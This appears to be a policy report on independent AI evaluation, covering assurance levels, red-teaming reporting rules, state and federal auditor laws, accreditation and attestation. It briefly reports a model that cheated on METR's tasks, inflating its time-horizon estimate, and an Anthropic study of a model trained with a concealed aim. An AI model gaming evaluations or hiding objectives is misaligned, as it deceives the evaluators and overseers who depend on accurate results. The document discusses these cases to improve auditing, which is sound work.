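Evaluators have already written a minimum standard for their own work, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, AEF-1 requires at least that evaluators can ask the model any question, have adequate computing power and time, and control the scope, methods and presentation of results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1, updated December 4, 2025. AEF-1 is separate from the Forum's 2026 letter on evaluators who work inside companies.

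SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for versions of a model without filters or safety training, refusing funding that depends on its findings, and disclosing whether anyone paid. Developers see its report in advance and can identify confidential business information, but they can't remove a result for being unfavourable.

If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited, it says so in the report. This is sensible, but it also shows that an evaluation may go ahead with less than the minimum access, and people who read only the launch post may not see the warning.

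Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 is also limited because it assumes the evaluator already has access. They describe a 2025 international exercise that tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers created tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. A report could fairly say that Kenya's institute took part in the evaluation, but readers still wouldn't know whether the institute could have repeated the test without the others.

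A single minimum also has to suit both a minor update and a model that could do its developer's research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are terrible.

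| Level | Time | Rough cost | What the auditor can see | Feasible (estimated in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | One system through an interface, in several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Some inner workings of the main systems; safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
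| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | All models, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. The auditor can catch dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor might conclude, "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that Model X reliably helps novices grow viruses," but couldn't say whether a more skilled tester would have got further, or whether the company's staff were using a more dangerous model internally. Brundage and colleagues place the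 best current practice at this level and recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI.

At AAL-2, the audit also covers how the company works, and the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. The auditor might conclude that the trial with ten undergraduates produced the results the company reported, and that the company followed its own rule when it released Model X. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

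At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope. Auditors can examine any system or decision and follow major training runs as they happen. Someone other than the company pays them. They might conclude that the company has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size. The auditors still have to trust that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

At AAL-4, auditors take almost nothing on trust. Several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice, test hardware for tampering, and pay rewards to whistleblowers. These methods are based on those used to verify arms-control treaties. The auditors might conclude, from checks designed to catch even determined cheating, that the company kept to an agreed ban on training Model X for weapons work. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

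The levels extend from one system to the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still be misleading. The developer may have given its own staff a version with fewer filters, or loosened a filter after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire when the facts they depend on change.

Readers would learn much more from "audited at AAL-1" than from "third-party evaluated". The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose grade only what an evaluator can see, but a single AAL grade combines time, access and scope, and an audit can be strong on one and weak on another. METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents involved only six days on site and covered a single incident, yet the investigators saw records that an AAL-1 auditor normally wouldn't. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic may also go beyond AAL-1 already, though nobody seems to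 have graded it.

### Reporting the facts

The best-developed reporting standard covers only chemical and biological risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist for the tests that developers describe in model cards, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Suppose a model card says only that Model X scored 61% on a virology test. To follow STREAM, the developer would also report:

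1. which threat the test is relevant to, and what score would have ruled the danger in or out;
2. how many questions there were, of what kind, and how it graded the answers;
3. which version it tested, which safeguards were on, and how it tried to get the best performance out of the model;
4. how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the result is;
5. how well people did on the same test, or why that comparison wouldn't make sense;
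6. what it concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

Readers would see the 61% very differently if the developer also had to report that expert virologists averaged 45% and that it had planned to treat only scores below 40% as reassuring.

STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test, although the account would at least let experts see that the test was bad. If details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the card. The standard was written for fixed benchmarks, so it doesn't cover red teaming, but many of its questions would also apply there.

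In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) come closer to a rule for red teaming. Their survey of 373 studies found no broad safety protocol that testers apply consistently to the leading models. They ask anyone who reports an attack success rate to state six things: the number of attempts allowed, which the tester should fix in advance; what generated the attacks; who or what judged the responses; when the testers stopped; how far the attempts depended on one another; and how uncertain the result is. In a sample of ten models, they found published single-attempt figures for seven, but only two had figures for a hundred attempts, which readers would need to assess the risk from persistent attackers.

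OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has a similar list for evaluators' reports. It covers the claim under test, the content of the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out its abilities, and checks that the result is valid. Two of its examples show how much an omission can matter:

- The UK's AI Security Institute found that a model did up to 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when it could use 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million.
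- METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could do tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After it discounted the tasks on which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6.

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to explain what kind of use a test represents. A test that imitates ordinary customers provides little evidence of how a system handles malicious ones.

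A reporting rule for "red-teamed" could combine these lists by making anyone who used the word answer the six questions that the Model X claim raises, from who tested to who checked the account. The claim might then become:

> Eight specialists from two outside organisations, four in biology and four in computer security, attacked Model X for six weeks. We chose them and paid a fixed fee. They used the version we planned to release, first with its filters on and then with them off. We agreed beforehand on 40 harmful tasks, with up to 100 attempts at each. A task counted as a failure if two other outside experts judged any answer usable. Model X failed 3 tasks with filters and 22 without. We have since blocked the three methods that worked, but nobody outside the company has tested the fixes. The specialists have published their own report, from which we removed two recipes.

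The reader now knows that Model X failed some of its tests, which the original sentence concealed without being false. She can also see that the model's safety depends mostly on its filters. With filters off, it gave usable help on more than half the tasks, so anyone who stole the weights would have a dangerous tool. The company admits that outsiders haven't tested its fixes, so she knows to ask about that next.

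The company that hired three freelancers would have to write something like, "Three freelancers used the chat window of an early version for one afternoon. We had not decided what would count as failure." Both companies could still open their paragraphs with "extensively red-teamed" with little harm. They wouldn't have to agree on what red teaming is or change how they test.

This is a big advantage over a definition, but it depends on people reading the paragraph. Most will see only the launch post, and the hospital hears about the model from a supplier. The rule should therefore require at least a link to the facts wherever a developer uses the word. Even then, someone at the hospital may not know whether 40 tasks is a lot. A minimum or an assurance level is more helpful to that person, because experts have already decided how much is enough.

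### Objections and replies

AI testing changes so fast that a standard could be out of date by the time it is published. Sixteen months after ISO and IEC began work on a red teaming standard, DIN still listed it as planned. OpenAI notes that evaluators used to treat models as chatbots, whereas today's models use tools and work through many steps. If a 2023 rule had required 200 hours of typing prompts, it would now push testers towards the wrong work. NIST keeps its approach general, but a framework general enough never to go out of date would probably also let developers count an afternoon of testing by three freelancers as red teaming.

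The facts worth reporting about a test change more slowly than testing methods do. It was useful in 2023 to ask which version of a model had been tested, and it still is. Reporting rules do need revising as new facts become relevant. Nobody had much reason to ask about a chatbot's token budget, for example, and McCaslin and colleagues call their checklist version 1 for this reason. The UK AI Security Institute reports that evaluators from several countries hadn't settled how flexible a report template should be. The objection that rules go out of date is strong against minimums that prescribe particular tests, but fairly weak against a duty to describe whatever test the developer ran.

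A minimum can also become a target. Suppose four of ten developers each do 1,000 hours of red teaming and the other six each do 50, for an average of 430. If a new rule requires 200 hours and all ten do exactly that, the label becomes more reliable because the six developers who did the least now do four times as much testing. However, the average falls by more than half.

It probably wouldn't go that far, because careful developers also test to find faults they want to fix, and graded levels give them a reason to exceed the minimum. More likely, developers would meet the required hours with poor work, such as 200 hours from people who know nothing about viruses. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that nobody can show a measure no longer serves its purpose without measuring the purpose separately. For red teaming, a regulator could check whether outsiders find fewer serious faults after release when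 developers have done more hours of testing.

SecureBio uses a similar check on its own tests. It keeps some tasks completely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the tasks its developer might have seen has probably learned those tasks specifically.

Developers can also game reporting rules. A developer could measure its model's failures after one, ten and a hundred attempts, then publish whichever figure looked best. To prevent this, Ulurmak and Kurban want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance. The target problem seems a good reason not to rely on a count of hours alone, but it doesn't seem to justify having no minimum.

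The other worry is that established companies will write rules to suit themselves, and they are in a position to try. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI and offered its own reports as a record of the practices to include. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn standards into criteria for outside assessors. OpenAI also takes part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI and in a consortium led by NIST.

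Evaluators have interests of their own. SecureBio helped write the standard it follows, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that would probably get more business if audits became normal.

Keeping all these people out would be hard, because few others know how to test a frontier model. A better safeguard is to examine the rules themselves. For example, OpenAI wants evaluators to test its models through Codex, its own coding tool, at least as a baseline. A good tool draws out more of a model's abilities, including the dangerous ones, so this request could easily make OpenAI's models look riskier, even though it sounds self-serving.

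OpenAI's own sentence about red-teaming GPT-6 Astra would fall far short of the company's playbook. The playbook is for outside evaluators' reports, so OpenAI hasn't broken it, but anyone can now ask why the company expects more detail from evaluators than it gave in that sentence.

Even a rule written in good faith could favor incumbents, because meeting minimum standards costs money. A $1 million audit, the low end for AAL-2, would cost a company above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, but would cost a company with $5 million in revenue 20%. Brundage and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recommending AAL-2 only for the most advanced developers. A reporting rule costs small companies much less, since a developer that kept notes on its testing could write the Model X paragraph in an hour.

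## Accreditation of evaluators and auditors

Under a reporting rule, a hospital could learn that eight outside specialists attacked Model X for six weeks, but not whether they were competent. Few buyers could judge that from a list of names, and under agreements such as the White House Accord, the company chooses the assessor. Accreditation would let a third party decide who is qualified to do the work.

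Accreditation is formal recognition by an authority that an evaluator or auditor is competent and impartial. It is easy to confuse with certification, licensing and registration. For a laboratory that tests Model X, the terms mean the following:

- Accreditation: an authority has examined the laboratory and found it competent and impartial for certain kinds of work.
- Certification: the laboratory, or another third party, formally states that Model X or its developer meets a standard.
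- Licensing: the government has given the laboratory permission to do the work, which would otherwise be illegal.
- Registration: the laboratory is on a list, usually because it filled in a form and paid a fee.

Accreditation is a claim about the auditor, while certification is a claim about what the auditor examined. Neither grades the audit itself, as the AI Assurance Levels would, so an accredited auditor can still carry out a very limited audit.

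### From accreditor to auditor to developer

AI already has one complete accreditation chain, for management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A certification body audits a developer against that standard and issues a certificate if the developer passes. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks the certification body.

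The accreditation body also needs criteria for assessing certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, provides them by adding AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know about AI, to an older standard for all bodies that certify management systems. In Anthropic's case, the accreditation body was ANAB. It had accredited Schellman, the firm whose chief executive criticised the White House Accord, before Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025.

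The certificate is evidence that a company has an orderly process for managing AI risks, but not that any particular model is safe. The auditors examine the company's processes and don't test whether a model will, for example, give instructions for making a virus.

No equivalent chain exists for red teaming or tests of dangerous capabilities. The nearest precedent is ISO/IEC 17025, under which accreditors assess testing laboratories of all kinds. A laboratory's accreditation lists the tests it covers, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't cite that accreditation for its pesticide results.

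### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

California's SB 813 comes close to accreditation. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, but the law sets no date for designating the first one.

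The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and explain its methods, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may take a reasonable market fee from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

This payment rule excludes only the crudest conflict of interest, which is payment that depends on the result. An evaluator might earn $500,000 a year from a developer and expect to lose the next five years' work if its report is harsh. It would then have $2.5 million at stake, even though its contract doesn't tie payment to the result. The agency could address this in its criteria, since the law also requires it to ensure that financial relationships don't affect an IVO's judgement.

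The June version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), was more ambitious. A seven-member commission would have written two kinds of standard, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. IVOs would have been "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system met the higher standard. In August the legislature removed the commission and both standards, so California will recognise expert assessors without specifying what a model has to achieve to satisfy them.

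Under the final text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with the same agency. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and supply its name and contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. It doesn't have to pass a test. Miller (2025), in *California AI auditor-accreditation bill advances in state legislature*, used the word "accreditation" for an early version of the bill, but the law that passed only requires auditors to register.

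Registered auditors do have duties, however. They may not audit their own work, or a company if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Staff can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, and anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit can't take part. The report must state what the auditor could not examine. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general.

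Licensed accountancy firms have an easier route, because they count as meeting the independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards and their reports cover the required subjects. This avoids duplicate rules, but it could also shift the market towards firms with more expertise in auditing than in viruses.

### Can a developer still say "third-party evaluated"?

AB 1405 applies to a test only if the test is a covered AI audit. Such an audit has to examine the internal controls, or other processes and systems, that a company has set up for its AI and needs in order to obey state law. Most of the work that developers call third-party evaluation doesn't meet this definition.

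| Work on Model X | Is it a covered AI audit? | Does AB 1405 stop the developer from saying "third-party evaluated"? |
|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers use the chat window for an afternoon | No | No |
| Eight specialists try to get dangerous answers out of it for six weeks | Probably not | No |
| Outsiders test filters that the developer promised in its SB 53 framework | Arguably | No |
| A firm checks whether the developer followed that framework | Yes | No |

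The filters are a borderline case because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to use filters that block requests about pathogens, a court could reasonably decide either way on whether those filters are systems "necessary for compliance with state law". If they are, anyone paid to audit them might have to register.

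The last column is the same in every row because AB 1405 regulates auditors, not what developers say about them. An unregistered firm that conducted a covered audit in 2029 would be breaking the law, but AB 1405 wouldn't forbid the developer from advertising the result. The enforcement section mentions only registered auditors, so any penalty for the firm would have to come from other state law. SB 813 reserves a title for designated auditors but leaves everyone else free to call themselves independent third parties.

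From 2029, the two laws would let a careful buyer, such as a hospital, ask for an auditor's registration number and look up the auditor's methods. The buyer would have reason to be suspicious of a compliance audit without a number, but not of a red-team exercise without one, because red-teamers probably won't need to register.

Some advocates have described the law as broader than it is. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says that AB 1405 bars any unregistered person or company from conducting "an AI audit". A ban that broad would have protected the label better, but it could also have required a university laboratory to register before publishing an audit of a model it had downloaded. The law's narrow definition allows such research without registration, which seems more valuable than the added protection. Regulating developers' claims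 could protect the label without restricting who may test models.

### Illinois, Virginia and Congress

Illinois, unlike California, will require independent audits of frontier developers. It became the first state to do so when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and starts on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

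The auditor's report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. These details would answer several of the six questions about the Model X claim. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

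But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which mostly means whether it wrote and followed its own adequate framework. A developer whose framework promised only a senior review would pass by holding one, and from 2028 it could truthfully say that it had been independently audited. Illinois also keeps no register of auditors and requires no accreditation, so the developer can choose anyone who can plausibly claim to be qualified.

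Virginia has only ordered a study of whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a legislative commission to report by November 1, 2026, and to consider licensing only if it recommended a framework.

The most demanding text is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal discussion draft that never became law. Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released it in June 2026. It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) twice a year. To get a licence, an IVO would have had to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate to keep the models it checked at "acceptable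 levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It would have lost the licence if those models fell short or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

The draft defined "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition has no numerical threshold, and two competent IVOs could easily disagree about how to apply it. Still, it would have required the auditor to judge whether the precautions were good enough, which the Illinois law doesn't do.

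The draft also made licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody proved wilful misconduct. This looks unwise given the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, in which liability did more than anything else to make sellers provide good quality. An evaluator with thirty staff could not insure itself against a pandemic, and might refuse the work without immunity. But the draft could have capped liability instead of removing it, which would have kept some financial penalty for carelessness in addition to the threat of losing the licence.

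In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether their precautions were adequate. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

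CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill, which would also override state audit rules, including those in Illinois. The bill had little prospect of a quick vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after the House sent the bill to committee on July 23. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

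| Measure | What an auditor needs | Must developers have an audit? | Who hires the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State designation, to be called an IVO | No | The company, if it wants one |
| California AB 1405 | Registration, for covered audits from 2029 | No | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Qualifications and no financial interest in the developer | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer |
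| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Competence for compliance audits; a federal licence for IVOs | Yes, yearly, with continuous assessment of the largest | The developer |

In all four, the company picks its own auditor, though *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) forbids payment that depends on the result of a compliance audit, and SB 813 does the same for IVOs.

### What happened in Gujarat

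The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The state regulator had to approve the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

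For two years the researchers changed the rules for about half of a group of 473 plants:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee.
3. They sent other technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
4. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

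The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

On these figures, a clean report was weak evidence that a plant complied. Of every 100 plants, 41 complied and 93 got a clean report. Even if the auditors never accused a complying plant, at most 41 of the 93 clean reports were true, or 44%. A plant picked at random from the group had a 41% chance of complying, so a clean report raised that chance by at most three percentage points.

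Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. That reduction would cut the 52 false reports in the example to about 10, so a clean report would be right about 80% of the time (41 out of 51). The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reduction.

The experiment is especially relevant here because the regulator had approved Gujarat's auditors as competent, but this had not made them honest. They evidently knew how to take accurate readings, since they produced many more of them once their incentives changed.

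### Which of the reforms would work for AI

Central payment is the easiest practice to transfer. If ten large developers each had two $1 million audits a year, the total would be $20 million. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If each of the ten had spent that minimum, the audits would come to 0.2% of their combined spending. A levy could cover this, so evaluators would no longer depend on any one developer for their fees. They might still depend on developers for access, and METR has admitted that its need for good relationships affected how it drafted its report on OpenAI's agents.

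Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could measure soot. Only a few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological viruses, and a different few can test whether it helps with hacking. Random assignment would still prevent a developer from hiring the most lenient evaluator every time if a subject had three qualified ones, but not if it had only one.

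Back-checks would work for only some AI tests. A second team can repeat a fixed benchmark if the first team keeps the exact version of the model, the prompts and the grading rules. In one respect this is easier than checking a chimney, because a copy of a model is identical to the original, while a chimney's emissions change from day to day. But a second team cannot check a general judgement, such as that a model has no hidden aims, by repeating a measurement.

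An accreditor could instead test auditors on those judgements. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only use the model through an ordinary interface, without access to its weights or training data. Accredited laboratories routinely analyse samples whose contents the test organiser already knows, and evaluators could do the same with deliberately flawed models. Passing would show only that an evaluator can find the kind of flaw somebody thought to plant, but it would still tell us more than a list of staff qualifications.

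Similar reforms may not work as well for AI as they did in Gujarat, for two reasons. First, the plants cut their pollution because the reports went to a regulator that could punish them, and a truthful report on Model X may change little if it goes only to the company's board. Second, Gujarat's auditors were dishonest about something easy to measure, while AI evaluators may be honest and still miss a danger because nobody knows how to test for it. Changing who pays them wouldn't help with that.

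### An overseer or a clearinghouse

Accreditors usually check an auditor at intervals. Two kinds of institution could go further, and they address different problems.

An overseer would inspect the auditors' work. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. The PCAOB sets standards for the firms that audit public companies, registers them, inspects samples of their audits and can punish them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues for a similar board for AI.

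Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be careful. But the firm's reputation didn't prevent the failure. The firm was punished only because Enron's collapse was impossible to miss, whereas a poor audit of Model X might never be discovered.

A clearinghouse between developers and auditors would collect the money, choose an auditor for each job and receive the report, which would make two of the Gujarat reforms permanent. Anthropic has proposed part of this. In a policy framework quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, published standards and possibly licences, but developers would still choose their own evaluators.

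| | Overseer | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem it addresses | Careless or incompetent audits | Auditors who want to please the client |
| When it acts | Mostly after the audit | Before the audit |
| Who pays the auditor | Still the developer | A common pool |
| Main weakness | It sees only a sample, and late | One captured or slow body could spoil every audit |

The PCAOB's findings suggest that inspection is necessary but not enough. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They deliberately choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these failures occurred in a profession with a century of practice, agreed standards and a powerful regulator, and one in which companies still pay their own auditors.

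If only one could exist, a clearinghouse seems better for frontier AI at present than an overseer. An overseer needs standards to inspect against, and most AI tests have none, while a clearinghouse can remove the main conflict of interest immediately. It would have to be independent of its funders, though. If developers held half the seats on its board, the conflict would continue within the clearinghouse.

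Neither institution should become the only route to an assessment. *Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, argues that an assessment's usefulness depends on whether its scope and independence suit its purpose. A narrow audit can establish whether a company met a stated requirement, but finding harms that nobody listed takes an exploratory inquiry. Assessors who work closely with a company get better access, while the most independent ones face no limits on what they investigate or how they describe it. Accredited auditors are well placed to do narrow audits that require working closely with a company, but others should remain free to conduct exploratory, independent inquiries without needing permission.

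### Is accreditation premature?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 partly because it considered the bill premature. California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what an audit should examine, so the group saw no sense in creating official auditors. It also feared that the state would favour particular methods before the field had matured.

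The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations had earlier made nearly the opposite complaint. Their letter about AB 1405, which the Assembly committee quotes, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors needed standards, credentials and accountability. The committee concluded that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits. By July 2026, legislators had removed audit requirements from several California bills, including SB 53.

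These are different organisations, so neither is contradicting itself. But the state can never require audits or recognise auditors if each step must wait for the other. A voluntary scheme with a deadline in 2028 is a fairly cautious way to start. Illinois's mandate also weakens the complaint, because developers there will need auditors from January 2028 whether or not anyone has recognised them.

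The Business Software Alliance is more convincing when it points out that SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have any experience, a record of similar work, outside accreditation or independently validated methods. The agency can and should add these requirements. The group would prefer California to rely on international accreditation, which is sensible for management systems, but there is no international scheme yet for tests of dangerous capabilities.

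The size of the auditor shortage depends on what the law covers. Auditing every company that uses AI to screen job applicants would take thousands of people, but Illinois's revenue threshold and the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds cover perhaps a dozen developers, which a few good teams could audit. The FRONTIER Act would also let IVOs subcontract specialised work, so an accountancy firm could run the audit and pay virologists to do the biology. Developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with room for clients. But under that timetable, the first licensed IVO might have no competitors, and the government would hesitate to revoke the only licence.

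Strict accreditation requirements could worsen the shortage of evaluators by excluding small groups that are excellent at one kind of test but can't afford a compliance department. Accrediting these groups for that test alone would let them keep doing it.

The most serious objection to accreditation is that it can lead people to trust an evaluator more than its methods justify. Once California designates an IVO, buyers may take its approval of Model X as the state's approval, even though the agency's website must carry a notice saying otherwise. If the IVO's methods can't detect hidden aims, its designation will make a weak conclusion look strong. The June federal draft would have had the same problem. It required an official to find an applicant's methods adequate for every category of catastrophic risk, including models that evade human control, before granting a licence. Because adequate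 methods don't exist for all of these risks, an honest official would probably have licensed nobody, and any licence granted would have certified a capability the evaluator didn't have.

This is a good argument against broad accreditation, but not against accreditation for specific tests, which is the kind chemistry laboratories have. An evaluator could be accredited to repeat a named virology benchmark, or to check that a company's filters were running, without being accredited to judge whether a model is aligned. The accreditor could add a test to the list once evaluators had shown they could do it on models with planted flaws, and remove tests that newer models had made obsolete. Model X's developer would then have to write "evaluated by a laboratory accredited for virology benchmarks". That phrase is clumsier than "independently verified", but a hospital could look up exactly what it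 covers.

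## Attestation and penalties for false claims

A hospital could look up which tests a laboratory's accreditation covers, but it would still have only the developer's word that the laboratory tested the version of Model X now on sale and got the result reported in the launch post. The hospital would have more reason to trust that claim if somebody attested to it, or if a false claim cost the developer money.

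People who sell AI assurance use "attestation" for three different things:

- A company officer signs a statement that the company did what it says it did.
- An outside auditor examines the company's statement against set criteria and signs an opinion on it. The auditor's signed statement under California's AB 1405 is of this kind.
- A protected computer or a mathematical proof shows that a particular program ran on particular data.

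A developer could truthfully call Model X "attested" after any of these, so the word could easily become another label that means very little.

### Officers' signatures

The best-known officers' statements are those required by American law, under which the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company have had to certify its financial reports since 2002. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the false certification was wilful. The main effect is probably to make officers check claims before they sign. If Model X's head of safety had to sign a statement that eight specialists tested the release version for six weeks, she would want to see the contracts and check the version number first.

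An early version of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. SB 53, which became law a year later, doesn't require an officer's signature.

Nobody outside the company checks an officer's statement, and a signature adds little to a vague sentence. The head of safety could sign "Model X was extensively red-teamed" without reading any test reports, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove the statement false.

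### SOC 2 and what the company chooses

SOC 2 reports are the established example of an auditor's opinion on a technology company. A cloud provider or payroll processor hires accountants to examine its controls over customers' data, such as a quarterly review of who has access. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind the reports, explains them in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. She says a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and that a licensed accountant must sign it. She also insists it is not a certification, because companies can have very different things examined.

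METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) shows how much the company decides. METR, the evaluator that investigated OpenAI's agents, had its accountants examine the platform on which it runs evaluations. The report contains METR's own assertion about the platform, followed by a description that METR wrote, and the auditor's opinion covers both the description and the design of the controls in it. METR also made or accepted several choices about scope:

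- It selected one category, security, out of five. The others are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so companies can choose among 31 combinations.
- It left out developers' sandboxes and accounts not used for live work.
- Amazon hosts the platform, and the auditor assumed that Amazon's controls were sound without examining them.
- It had a Type 1 report, which covers whether the controls were well designed on one date, August 1, 2025. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

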